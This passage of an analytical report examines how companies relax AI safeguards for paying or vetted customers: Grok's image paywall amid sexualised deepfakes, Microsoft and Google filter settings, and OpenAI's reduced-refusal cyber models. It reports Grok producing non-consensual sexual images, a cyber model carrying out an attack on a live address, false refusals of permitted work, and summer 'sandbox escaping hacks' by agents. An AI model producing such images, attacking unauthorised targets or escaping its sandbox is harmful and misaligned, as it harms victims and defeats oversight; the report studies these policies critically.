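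X was also slow to remove the images. About 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X took down a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

### Whether the fee reduced abuse

The paywall probably reduced the number of explicit images on Grok's public account. The Associated Press noticed fewer on the first day, and Conger and colleagues wrote that the paywall cut the number of images significantly, but neither gave a figure. The best baseline is a 24-hour count from early January, before the paywall, by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that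 Oh found the account posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or 85% of its output.

*X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, an unsigned and undated news summary from The Gentle Light, attributes to Oh a figure of roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour after the paywall, about 60% of output. This is weak evidence, but if the number is right, the rate fell by about 78%.

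AI Forensics found that verified users, who on X are mostly people paying for a checkmark, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and everybody else had stopped, output would have fallen by 78%, in line with Oh's count. The agreement may be partly luck, since Oh counted only sexualised images while AI Forensics counted all images, and on different days. Still, it suggests that the fee removed people who would not pay and had little effect on people who already did. The remaining 1,500 an hour would also have been about 19 times the average of 79 that Oh had found on the five other leading websites for sexualised images.

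| Period | Who could get images from the Grok account | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December 2025 | Everyone, within daily limits | 311,762 images (Conger and colleagues) |
| 31 December–8 January | Everyone, within daily limits | Over 4.4 million images, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) |
| One day in early January | Everyone, within daily limits | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour, 85% of output (Oh) |
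| After the paywall of 9 January | Subscribers | About 1,500 harmful images an hour, 60% of output (attributed to Oh, weak source) |
| 13–14 January | Subscribers, probably with new filters | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) |

The proportion of sexualised images is better evidence of filtering than the total. A paywall that applies equally to all images should reduce the harmless ones along with the rest, and the sexualised share did remain high if the 60% figure is right. By 13 and 14 January it had fallen to under a tenth. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had installed some safeguards, presumably just before it announced them. The last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because "minimal attire" is not quite the same as sexualised content, but a fall from around half of all images is too large for that difference to explain much of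 it. Unlike the fee, the filters seem to have made refusals depend on the content of the request.

These counts cover only the public account, not the edit button, the website or the app, so some of the decline may be people moving to those. AI Forensics examined two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it does not show how many people moved.

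Research on an earlier crackdown suggests that displacement is plausible. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the spring of 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a law against intimate deepfakes and MrDeepfakes, a large forum for them, closed. It compared a section of the message board 4chan with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other forums that estimates how many posts the section would have received without these events. The section received an average of 3,294 more posts than its control. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. The statistical support is modest (a p-value of 0.10), and 4chan had been offline for eleven days just before, which complicates the comparison. Still, people who lost one source appear to have looked for another, and Grok's users had free alternatives from the same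 company.

### Traceability and the charge of profiting from abuse

xAI's stated reason for limiting images to subscribers, as Kapoor reports it, was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. This is a serious argument, since a payment card leaves a trail for the police and may deter some people.

Emma Pickering, head of technology-facilitated abuse at Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, accepted that the paywall "may marginally reduce volume and improve traceability". But she called the decision "the monetisation of abuse" because X could now profit from the abuse. She also thought traceability offered victims little comfort while so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction.

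Refuge was probably too pessimistic about volume, since a cut of around three quarters on the public account would be more than marginal. Its doubts about traceability look well founded. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that users can give false details and pay by temporary means. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, found explicit fakes of herself on X and told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. These people had given X their payment details and still made the images in public, under their own accounts. X suspended some users, according to Lawfare, but many victims told reporters that their complaints went unanswered. Requiring a card number is unlikely to deter people who see that nobody follows it up.

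The Associated Press noted that Grok's subscriber numbers were not public, so it is unknown how many people paid in response to the message or how much X earned from the paywall. Attention may have been worth more to the company than subscriptions. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. xAI completed a $20 billion funding round the same week, though it had presumably negotiated the round before the scandal. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

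The company's earlier decisions also suggest that the problem did not start with revenue from the paywall. CNN reported that Musk had complained about Grok Imagine's guardrails at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, and that three key members of the safety team left in the same period. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, that team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. This is consistent with the company wanting a permissive product to attract users, and charging for it only when the permissiveness became a scandal.

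### What regulators did

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X then changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. The article also cites Reuters reporting that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said the subject had not consented.

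California also opened an investigation in January. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok, then investigated under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. As of 3 December 2026 it had not reached a decision. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in those reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In January, AI Forensics instead treated Grok's separate website and app as outside the law's reach, which would give the company a reason to fix the problem on X but not on the website or app.

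Meanwhile, the EU changed its rules on the AI systems themselves. The AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit and informed consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

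The ban covers general chatbots as well as specialist "nudify" apps, because providers must build in adequate safeguards before they put a system on the EU market. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The person in the picture must consent, and payment by the user cannot replace that consent. However, the ban applies to images that show intimate parts or explicit activity. Read literally, it may not cover the many January images that showed people in bikinis, although X's own rule of 14 January does.

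Enforcement has barely begun. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition will achieve much when the Commission has not yet enforced its existing rules.

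### OpenAI's plan to use age as the condition

OpenAI proposed a milder, text-only product with a different condition for access, the user's age. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December. OpenAI planned to estimate each user's age from their behaviour and treat anyone it was unsure about as a minor. An adult wrongly treated as a minor could prove their age with an identity document or a selfie.

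For erotic fiction, an age check tracks the risk much better than a fee does, but only if the check works. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-check system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, and that members of the company's advisory council on well-being opposed the plan. They worried, among other things, about emotional dependence, which an age check does not prevent in adults, who made up most of Replika's users.

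OpenAI postponed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again. In late March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors objected. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons both for and against launching, since erotica might have brought in users and subscriptions but also threatened the company's reputation with investors.

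### The four tests applied

None of the paid unlocks had a condition that tracked the risk very well. Replika's subscription may have kept out some children, because many do not have a payment card, but it did nothing to protect vulnerable adults. Grok's paywall was worse, because it added false refusals without stopping harmful requests. Free users could not generate a picture of a cat in a hat, while subscribers could still generate an image of a neighbour undressed. No information about the buyer would have fixed this, because it could not show whether the person in the photograph had agreed. Such images need a content filter first, and an identity check can at most support it.

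X always professed zero tolerance of child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but no limit dependably applied to subscribers until at least 14 January. The limit X then announced was an improvement because it covered paying customers too, but part of it depended on local law and none of it applied to Grok's website or app. Replika's ban on erotic roleplay applied to every customer, but it lasted less than two months for longer-standing customers.

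Monitoring is harder to judge from outside. Payment gave X better records of who was asking, but a safety team of two or three people could not have reviewed much of that data. The company claims better traceability, but the partial paywall also made outside scrutiny harder by pushing free users from public replies to private tools, where researchers could no longer count the images.

Grok's baseline became stricter after the paywall, the opposite of what one would fear from a company selling unlocks. But governments on several continents were threatening X at the time, and two had blocked Grok. X first responded by charging a fee, and announced a restriction on the images themselves about five days later. Replika's case raises a different worry, that a seller may be unable to take an unlock back. Luka could switch off erotic roleplay for everyone within days, but it could not keep it off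 for the customers who had come to depend on it.

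## Cloud customers who can switch filters off: Microsoft and Google

Many companies rent a language model from a cloud service and build it into a product, such as a game or a tool for searching legal documents. The cloud provider surrounds the model with classifiers, some of which the customer can adjust. X required only that its subscribers pay $8 a month. Microsoft and Google set conditions that sound more responsible, but some of these depend on the size of the customer's account or the type of contract.

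### Why customers want less filtering

Plenty of legitimate work involves text that a filter may block. A company that uses a model to moderate a forum has to show it the threats and slurs it wants to remove. A law firm may need a summary of witness statements about an assault, and a hospital may need to sort records that mention self-harm. (Google forbids clinical use on its cloud but allows non-clinical research and administration.) Filters can also interfere with fiction. In *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one developer wrote that the filter for sexual content rated flirting between characters as high risk. The developer expected to have to drop romance from the game unless the filter could be turned off.

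Customers may need confidentiality whether or not they want the filter off. A law firm may have no right to let a cloud provider's staff read its clients' papers, even if it is content with the filter. A novelist may want the filter off but not mind who reads the drafts. Microsoft sensibly has separate application forms for the two requests, though a customer can apply for both.

### Microsoft's guardrails

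Azure's guardrails, which Microsoft used to call content filters, check text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. For each category the customer chooses a severity level, and the guardrail flags anything at or above it. A guardrail set to "high" flags only the most severe content.

Every customer can move these thresholds, but customers need approval to turn a guardrail partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners that have one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. Sellers generally assign an account team, the staff who look after a particular customer, to customers they expect to be worth the expense. Applicants must meet further requirements, which Microsoft does not specify in its access rules and which may well include the intended use. The same conditions apply to changes in abuse monitoring, and Microsoft may be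 stricter about monitoring for some advanced models.

Microsoft had a similar rule in 2024, when it vetted everyone who wanted to use the service. According to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers had to register and declare every planned use, and could use the models only for those purposes. By 2026 Microsoft had opened most models to all Azure customers without a form, so it no longer checked every customer's purpose. Managed status remained a route to the unlocks.

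Two applicants have described how Microsoft refused them. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, writes on behalf of a startup that handles sensitive data. The startup had already relaxed its filters as far as it could, but a guardrail still blocked one prompt, even after staff had removed anything that could be misread. Microsoft rejected its application for modified guardrails, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and added that it was not then accepting applications for managed status. Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, reports that Microsoft gave the same one-word reason for refusing a startup that had a Microsoft-sponsored account and believed it had a customer manager. The startup wanted the filter off because replies took an average of 50 seconds to begin.

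These are individual complaints on a Microsoft help forum, where satisfied customers have little reason to post, so they don't show how often Microsoft refuses. They do show that Microsoft gave both customers the same reason, which concerned their type of account, although their needs differed. Bell's need was the kind the unlock exists to serve, while Hussein's was about speed, and a reviewer might have rejected it on its merits.

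A customer may also have a financial reason to leave filters on. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment* (2023) reports that Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims, and to pay any damages, provided they had used the built-in guardrails and filters. If providers offered similar protection for other kinds of harm, on the same condition, customers would think harder before asking to turn filters off.

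### What human review adds

Microsoft's abuse monitoring starts with classifiers that label harmful content. Other software looks for patterns across the customer's traffic, and gives a higher score to frequent or severe content and to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. A language model may review a sample of what these steps flag. Microsoft employees review cases when the automated review is unavailable, or when its result on a complicated case is too uncertain. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

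Microsoft skips the employee review for customers with modified abuse monitoring. The automated steps appear to continue, because Microsoft still notifies these customers of suspected abuse, but it warns that detection "may be less accurate". The waiver removes human judgement from the cases that are hardest for software to classify. A security firm testing its own systems and a criminal attacking someone else's may send similar prompts, so the software could miss the criminal or wrongly flag the firm. It may also miss one employee who misuses a large company's account, since a few bad prompts are hard to spot among thousands of ordinary ones.

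A waiver can still be reasonable, especially if the customer monitors its own employees, but Microsoft then depends on that customer to investigate itself.

### Google's scores and thresholds

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for cloud customers, describes filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. In each category, a reply gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that it is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Google sorts both scores into four levels, from negligible to high. A sample reply in the guide scores 0.95 for probability (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium) in the dangerous content category.

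The customer then sets a threshold. The "block only high" setting stops a reply if either score is high, so it would stop the sample reply for its probability score alone. Stricter settings also stop replies with a medium or low score.

Developers can reach Gemini models through a second service, the Gemini API, whose filters block content based only on the probability that it is unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* distinguishes probability from severity with an example: "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" might be more severe. A filter that ignores severity can let through a reply that is unlikely to be unsafe but would be disastrous if it were. That hardly matters for a game's dialogue, but it could matter a great deal for questions about poisons.

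Customers cannot switch off every filter. On Google's cloud, fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, developers cannot disable the protections that all Gemini models have against severe harms, listed as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. But Google can make exceptions. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reported that trusted cyber defenders would get that model first, without its cyber guardrails.

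Filters that customers cannot turn off also produce false refusals. In *Getting blocked by Safety Settings on UN reports*, a user had permission to turn off the adjustable filters, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still rejected a UNICEF report as prohibited content, a label that usually refers to child sexual abuse material. People working on child protection are especially likely to have this problem, and no payment or contract would have solved it. A more accurate filter would be a better remedy than an exemption, which would weaken the limit Google most needs to keep firm.

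### From invoiced billing to "off" by default

When Gemini 1.5 was current, customers of Google's cloud could not simply turn off all blocking. A developer who chose the setting for this, BLOCK_NONE, could get an error message. One participant in the forum discussion about games copied it: "User has requested a restricted HarmBlockThreshold setting BLOCK_NONE." The message listed two ways to get access: getting onto an approved list through a Google account team, or "switching your account type to monthly invoiced billing". Another developer posted the same message in *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, and a reply in *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help* quotes Google documentation with the same two options.

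The game developer who started the forum discussion found that invoiced billing was open only to businesses that were at least a year old and expected to spend at least $40,000 a year on Google Cloud. The developer's one-person company was too new and spent too little. The $40,000 would have bought ordinary cloud services, and much of it could have gone on storage or computing unrelated to AI, so it was not a fee for the unlock. This route still came close to a paid unlock, because eligibility depended partly on expected spending and the error message included no question about why the customer wanted an unfiltered model.

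Google later made the question mostly irrelevant by turning the adjustable filters off by default. This has applied to every customer on its cloud since Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the developer API, the default changed in stages. In July 2024, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default. According to a copy of later Google documentation hosted by Apidog, the default became "Block none" with updated versions of Gemini 1.5. By late 2026, it was "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

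In late 2026 Google still limits who can use BLOCK_NONE on its cloud, although anyone can use OFF and neither setting blocks anything. Only BLOCK_NONE returns safety scores, which a customer could use to build its own filter. Google therefore restricts the setting that is more useful to a careful developer, which looks more like an outdated rule than a considered policy.

### Three explanations for the new default

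Google's explanation is that its models improved. It keeps the extra filters off "due to the model's inherent safety", and tells cloud customers that it designed advanced models to give safe responses without them. If training has replaced the filters, turning them on should now stop few harmful replies. Google's guides give no figures on this, but outside researchers could test it cheaply by sending risky prompts to a current model with the filter off, scoring the replies, and counting how many harmful ones the old default would have blocked.

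A little evidence supports Google's explanation. RandomGuy, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, complains that the models kept blocking strong language in fiction whatever settings the writer chose. But the explanation fits ordinary use better than deliberate misuse. Google warns in the same cloud guide that its models can still produce harmful responses, especially when users explicitly prompt them to. It also offers a free jailbreak classifier, which is also off by default.

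Google may also have loosened its filters to win business, because a developer whose game can't include flirting may go to a competitor. But the change counts against the theory that Google was selling relief from false refusals, since it applied to everyone at no charge, including customers who spend far less than $40,000 a year. A company that wanted to profit from looser filters would have kept the default strict and continued to steer people towards invoiced billing.

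The new default also shifts responsibility to developers. Google's filter used to apply unless a developer changed it, and under the terms quoted in the forum discussion, developers were supposed to lower the settings only if "necessary and appropriate". The adjustable filters are now off by default, so someone building an app for a vulnerable audience has to know that they exist and turn them on. Google's cloud terms forbid services aimed at people under 18 or likely to attract them, but teenagers can still open an app despite that rule.

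Google loosened the baseline for its adjustable filters, whatever its motive. Competition gave it a reason to do so, and better model training probably kept the added risk tolerable. The available evidence doesn't show how much protection users lost, but those using carelessly built apps bear most of the risk.

### Whose prompts can Google's staff read?

Google no longer uses account status to decide who may turn off most filters, but it still uses it to decide whose prompts it may log to check for abuse. In September 2025, it exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts from this logging. It could keep suspicious prompts from other customers under its standard terms for up to 30 days. By August 2026, Google had raised that limit to 90 days and was exempting customers with a Master Agreement, a contract that replaces the standard online terms. Other customers could apply for an exemption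 through a form. In late November 2026, Google's rules kept the automatic exemption but no longer mentioned the form. Google can therefore keep small customers' suspicious prompts for longer than it could a year earlier, and those customers may no longer be able to request an exemption.

Google treats other companies' models differently. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* lets it keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days and have staff review them, regardless of any earlier agreement with the customer. In November Google applied this to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to several from OpenAI, and logged every prompt and reply. Some projects can still get zero data retention, but the model's developer has to approve it. Google can therefore monitor its largest customers when a model seems risky enough or a supplier insists, so it is choosing to treat those customers more lightly on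 most of its own models.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Google was first offering Argon to a select group through its Fairwind Program. Such vetting is a much better guide to risk than a customer's spending. But Google's monitoring rules for the version of Argon with fewer cyber restrictions vary by contract. Its staff may read flagged prompts from customers on the standard terms but, by default, not from those with a Master Agreement. Software can analyse the logs of both. Two security firms could therefore use the same model for the same work and get different levels of human review.

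| Safeguard, as of late 2026 | Who can have it relaxed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's severity thresholds | Every customer |
| Microsoft's guardrails, switched off | Managed customers and eligible programmes, with approval |
| Human review at Microsoft | The same, with stricter criteria possible for some advanced models |
| Google's adjustable filters | Off by default for everyone, from Gemini 2.5 |
| Human review at Google, for its own models | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
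| Logging of designated partner models on Google's cloud | Some projects, if the model's developer approves |
| Google's filter for child sexual abuse material | No customer |

### What account status says about risk

Account status is some indication of risk. A managed or invoiced customer is usually an established business with a known address and something to lose. One participant in the forum discussion defended Google's billing condition by saying it gave the company a legal entity to hold responsible. The prospect of being held responsible would deter some people.

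The same facts are weak evidence of a customer's purpose. Whether a company spends $40,000 a year on data storage or a one-person studio spends $400, the amount indicates only the customer's size and ability to pay.

The game developer's plans show how an unlock can reach people other than the customer who obtained it. Trial players would get the default filters, while those who upgraded to a paid account would get looser ones after ticking a box to say they were over 18. The developer had looked into proper age checks and found the problem more or less intractable. At the time the upgrade was still in testing, and only the developer could use it. If it had launched, members of the public could have paid to unlock a setting that Google told developers to use with care, and Google would have learned nothing about those players through its billing conditions or its account team.

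A check on purpose, open to customers of any size, would track risk better. Microsoft had part of such a check in 2024, when it required every customer to declare its intended uses. Comparing those declarations with later use takes staff time, which a cloud company can easily justify for a large account. For a startup like Bell's, the review might cost more than the account earns, and turning the startup down as "Unmanaged" costs much less.

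## OpenAI's reduced refusals for verified security teams

Microsoft and Google often decide what to unlock based on a customer's account type. In computer security, OpenAI also considers the customer's purpose, at least for its more dangerous unlocks. Security teams have to find weaknesses before attackers do, and sometimes have to break in to prove that a weakness is real. OpenAI's public models refuse much of this work. Since February 2026, customers have been able to get fewer refusals by proving their identity and, in some cases, explaining what they do.

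### From an ID check to a product line

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that use its API to verify themselves. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, but did not tell IT Brew which threats it meant. Three months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that people thought to be linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, were extracting large amounts of data through the API. The check may therefore have protected OpenAI's business as well as the public.

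Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the check a "baby step" because it identified an organisation rather than each user, and because criminals can hijack an account that has passed. Organisations had to pass it to use some of the more advanced models, but passing didn't reduce any refusals.

OpenAI's API also has usage tiers, which depend on how much a customer has paid. A higher tier raises the customer's rate limits, which cap how much it can send in a given time, but doesn't change which requests the models refuse.

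OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and the program linked refusals to users' identities. OpenAI pointed out that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from an intruder who has stolen it. Individuals could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

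Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often, for customers willing to go through further checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on objective criteria such as know-your-customer (KYC) verification, and to automate the decisions over time.

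By June the programme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and in August OpenAI split it into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The first version of the restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May, was mainly more permissive than the public GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. According to OpenAI, the full version in June was also somewhat more capable, scoring 85.6% on the security test CyberGym against 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

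The latest model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, reports OpenAI's score of 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber had scored 32.1%. The directory also reports that OpenAI rates the new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. A customer with the highest approval now gets a model that is better at attacks as well as fewer refusals, so a mistake in vetting could do more damage than in May.

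### What each level unlocks

OpenAI illustrated the levels with two requests in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The first asked for working code to exploit a published flaw in the web-development toolkit React. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused, or offered safer help such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

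The second request was to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack and retrieved information from the machine. The target was a test service, but the prompt contained no evidence that the user had permission to attack it, so protection against misuse had to come from vetting the customer beforehand and monitoring the account afterwards.

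In August OpenAI published figures from an internal test of how often its models answer advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the classifiers around the model, it answered 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference here because the model's own training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a separate model to get past those refusals. Blue probably matters much more for routine work such as analysing malware, where the classifiers are the main obstacle, but the August test did not cover that work.

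Because of the jump to 95%, much depends on vetting. Suppose attackers send 1,000 requests like those in the test. At OpenAI's rates, the public model would answer 15 of them. If the attackers could send 16 of the 1,000 to GPT-5.6-Cyber through approved accounts instead, the total answered would double to about 30. Real attackers would reword their requests and get more out of the public model, so the effect would probably be smaller. Even so, Wybitul's condition that verification must deter nearly all adversaries is demanding at a 95% answer rate.

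Which level a customer needs now depends on the model. The table shows OpenAI's rules as of late November 2026.

| Model | Standard (no approval) | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Normal refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
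| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Risk explains at least part of this pattern. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra because the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. It makes sense to demand more before reducing refusals on such a model.

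The rule for Blue, the middle group, is odder. A Blue user whose employer has Red approval can get reduced refusals on Astra, while a Blue user working alone can't, even if both passed the same individual checks. An organisation can supervise its staff, which may justify some difference. OpenAI is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, its rule is close to Google's and Microsoft's use of account status.

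### Controls on approved customers

Approval doesn't reduce any refusals by itself. An owner of the customer's account has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or API projects. The employee must then switch it on before making a request in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For newer models on the API, the customer's software has to ask for it in each request. (Some older models keep their previous behaviour in software that has no switch.)

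This keeps a company's ordinary work under the normal refusals and makes employees less likely to use the unlock by accident. It does little about stolen accounts, since a thief could turn on the same switch. To make theft harder, OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and register at least one physical security key, a small device used for logging in. Members can also log in with a passkey, which may be stored on a phone or computer, so an attacker would not always have to steal the physical key. Members who turn off the extra security, or no longer have a registered key, can lose their approval. Organisations go through a separate process.

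OpenAI allows Daybreak only for internal work on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. The customer may not resell access, relay requests for others, or build the unlocked model into a product. In June OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation account for this internal work. By November a company could keep Daybreak in a separate project within an account that also served its own customers. The newer arrangement is more convenient, but it depends on the company setting up its projects correctly.

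Security vendors can do some of what these rules forbid if they join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that partners could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and they could apply for Blue or Red, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

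The partner keeps control of the model and does not give its client access. It probably also knows the client's systems far better than OpenAI does, which makes it a better judge of whether a test is authorised. But it earns money from each engagement, so it too has a conflict of interest. OpenAI says safeguards "can include" identity verification, defined scopes and logging, depending on the work. That wording does not specify which safeguards apply in a given case.

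GPT-6 Cyber has the tightest conditions. OpenAI is starting with a small number of approved customers because of concern about cyberattacks, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Approval for Red does not include access to GPT-6 Cyber. API requests must also come from network addresses on an approved list, so a thief with a stolen password would also need to get into the customer's network.

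Vetting customers can't prevent an honest customer's AI agent from attacking something it was never asked to attack. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. At the time, it only "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to use a mode of Codex that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. After what CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) calls a summer of "sandbox escaping hacks", OpenAI said it had trained GPT‑6 Cyber to be more cautious about users' intent. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes training to keep the model within the scope that researchers set.

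### Whether a customer can buy approval

OpenAI's rules include the sentence "A commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access." The June version contained the same sentence about GPT-5.5-Cyber. If OpenAI follows this rule, customers cannot get reduced refusals through Daybreak just by paying. But a company that does not sell approval outright can still favour customers who are worth more to it.

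Individuals need an eligible paid plan before they can start the identity check. This excludes researchers who use the free version, although paying does not itself earn approval.

When OpenAI launched Red in August, it said both levels were open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November only businesses could apply for Red, though OpenAI noted that some individuals might have access as an exception. There are good reasons to prefer organisations for a model that answers 95% of advanced attack requests, because an organisation can control its employees' accounts and has more to lose from a scandal. Organisations also tend to spend more, so OpenAI would choose much the same rule for safety as for revenue.

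Reviewers also have some discretion. They consider identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion fits awkwardly with OpenAI's earlier promise of objective criteria. It could favour a volunteer who maintains widely used free software or, just as easily, a large vendor with thousands of clients, which would also be a valuable customer.

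OpenAI treats cyber defence as a business. Forlini's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (September 2026) compares OpenAI's pairing of a security model with a security product to the way it sells GPT models and ChatGPT. In its August post on the partner programme, OpenAI invites companies to contact its sales team. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, which TrustList describes as well above the price of the general GPT-6 models. Approval has also given some Daybreak organisations access to GPT-6 Astra before ordinary paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

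However, OpenAI subsidises some of the work. It committed $10 million in API credits to defenders in February, and its *Daybreak* page now advertises $1 billion in Daybreak credits. Such credits make ability to pay less important, although software companies also use them to attract customers who will pay later.

The best evidence on whether money influences approval would be approval rates for large and small applicants with similar plans. OpenAI does not appear to have published these rates, how many applications it has received, approved and rejected, or how often approved customers misuse their access. The "thousands" of individuals it mentioned in April were a target for expansion, not a count of members. Without published figures, outsiders can judge whether the written rules are reasonable, but not whether OpenAI applies them evenly.

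### Researchers who were turned away

Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. The programme is supposed to help them, but some can't be admitted.

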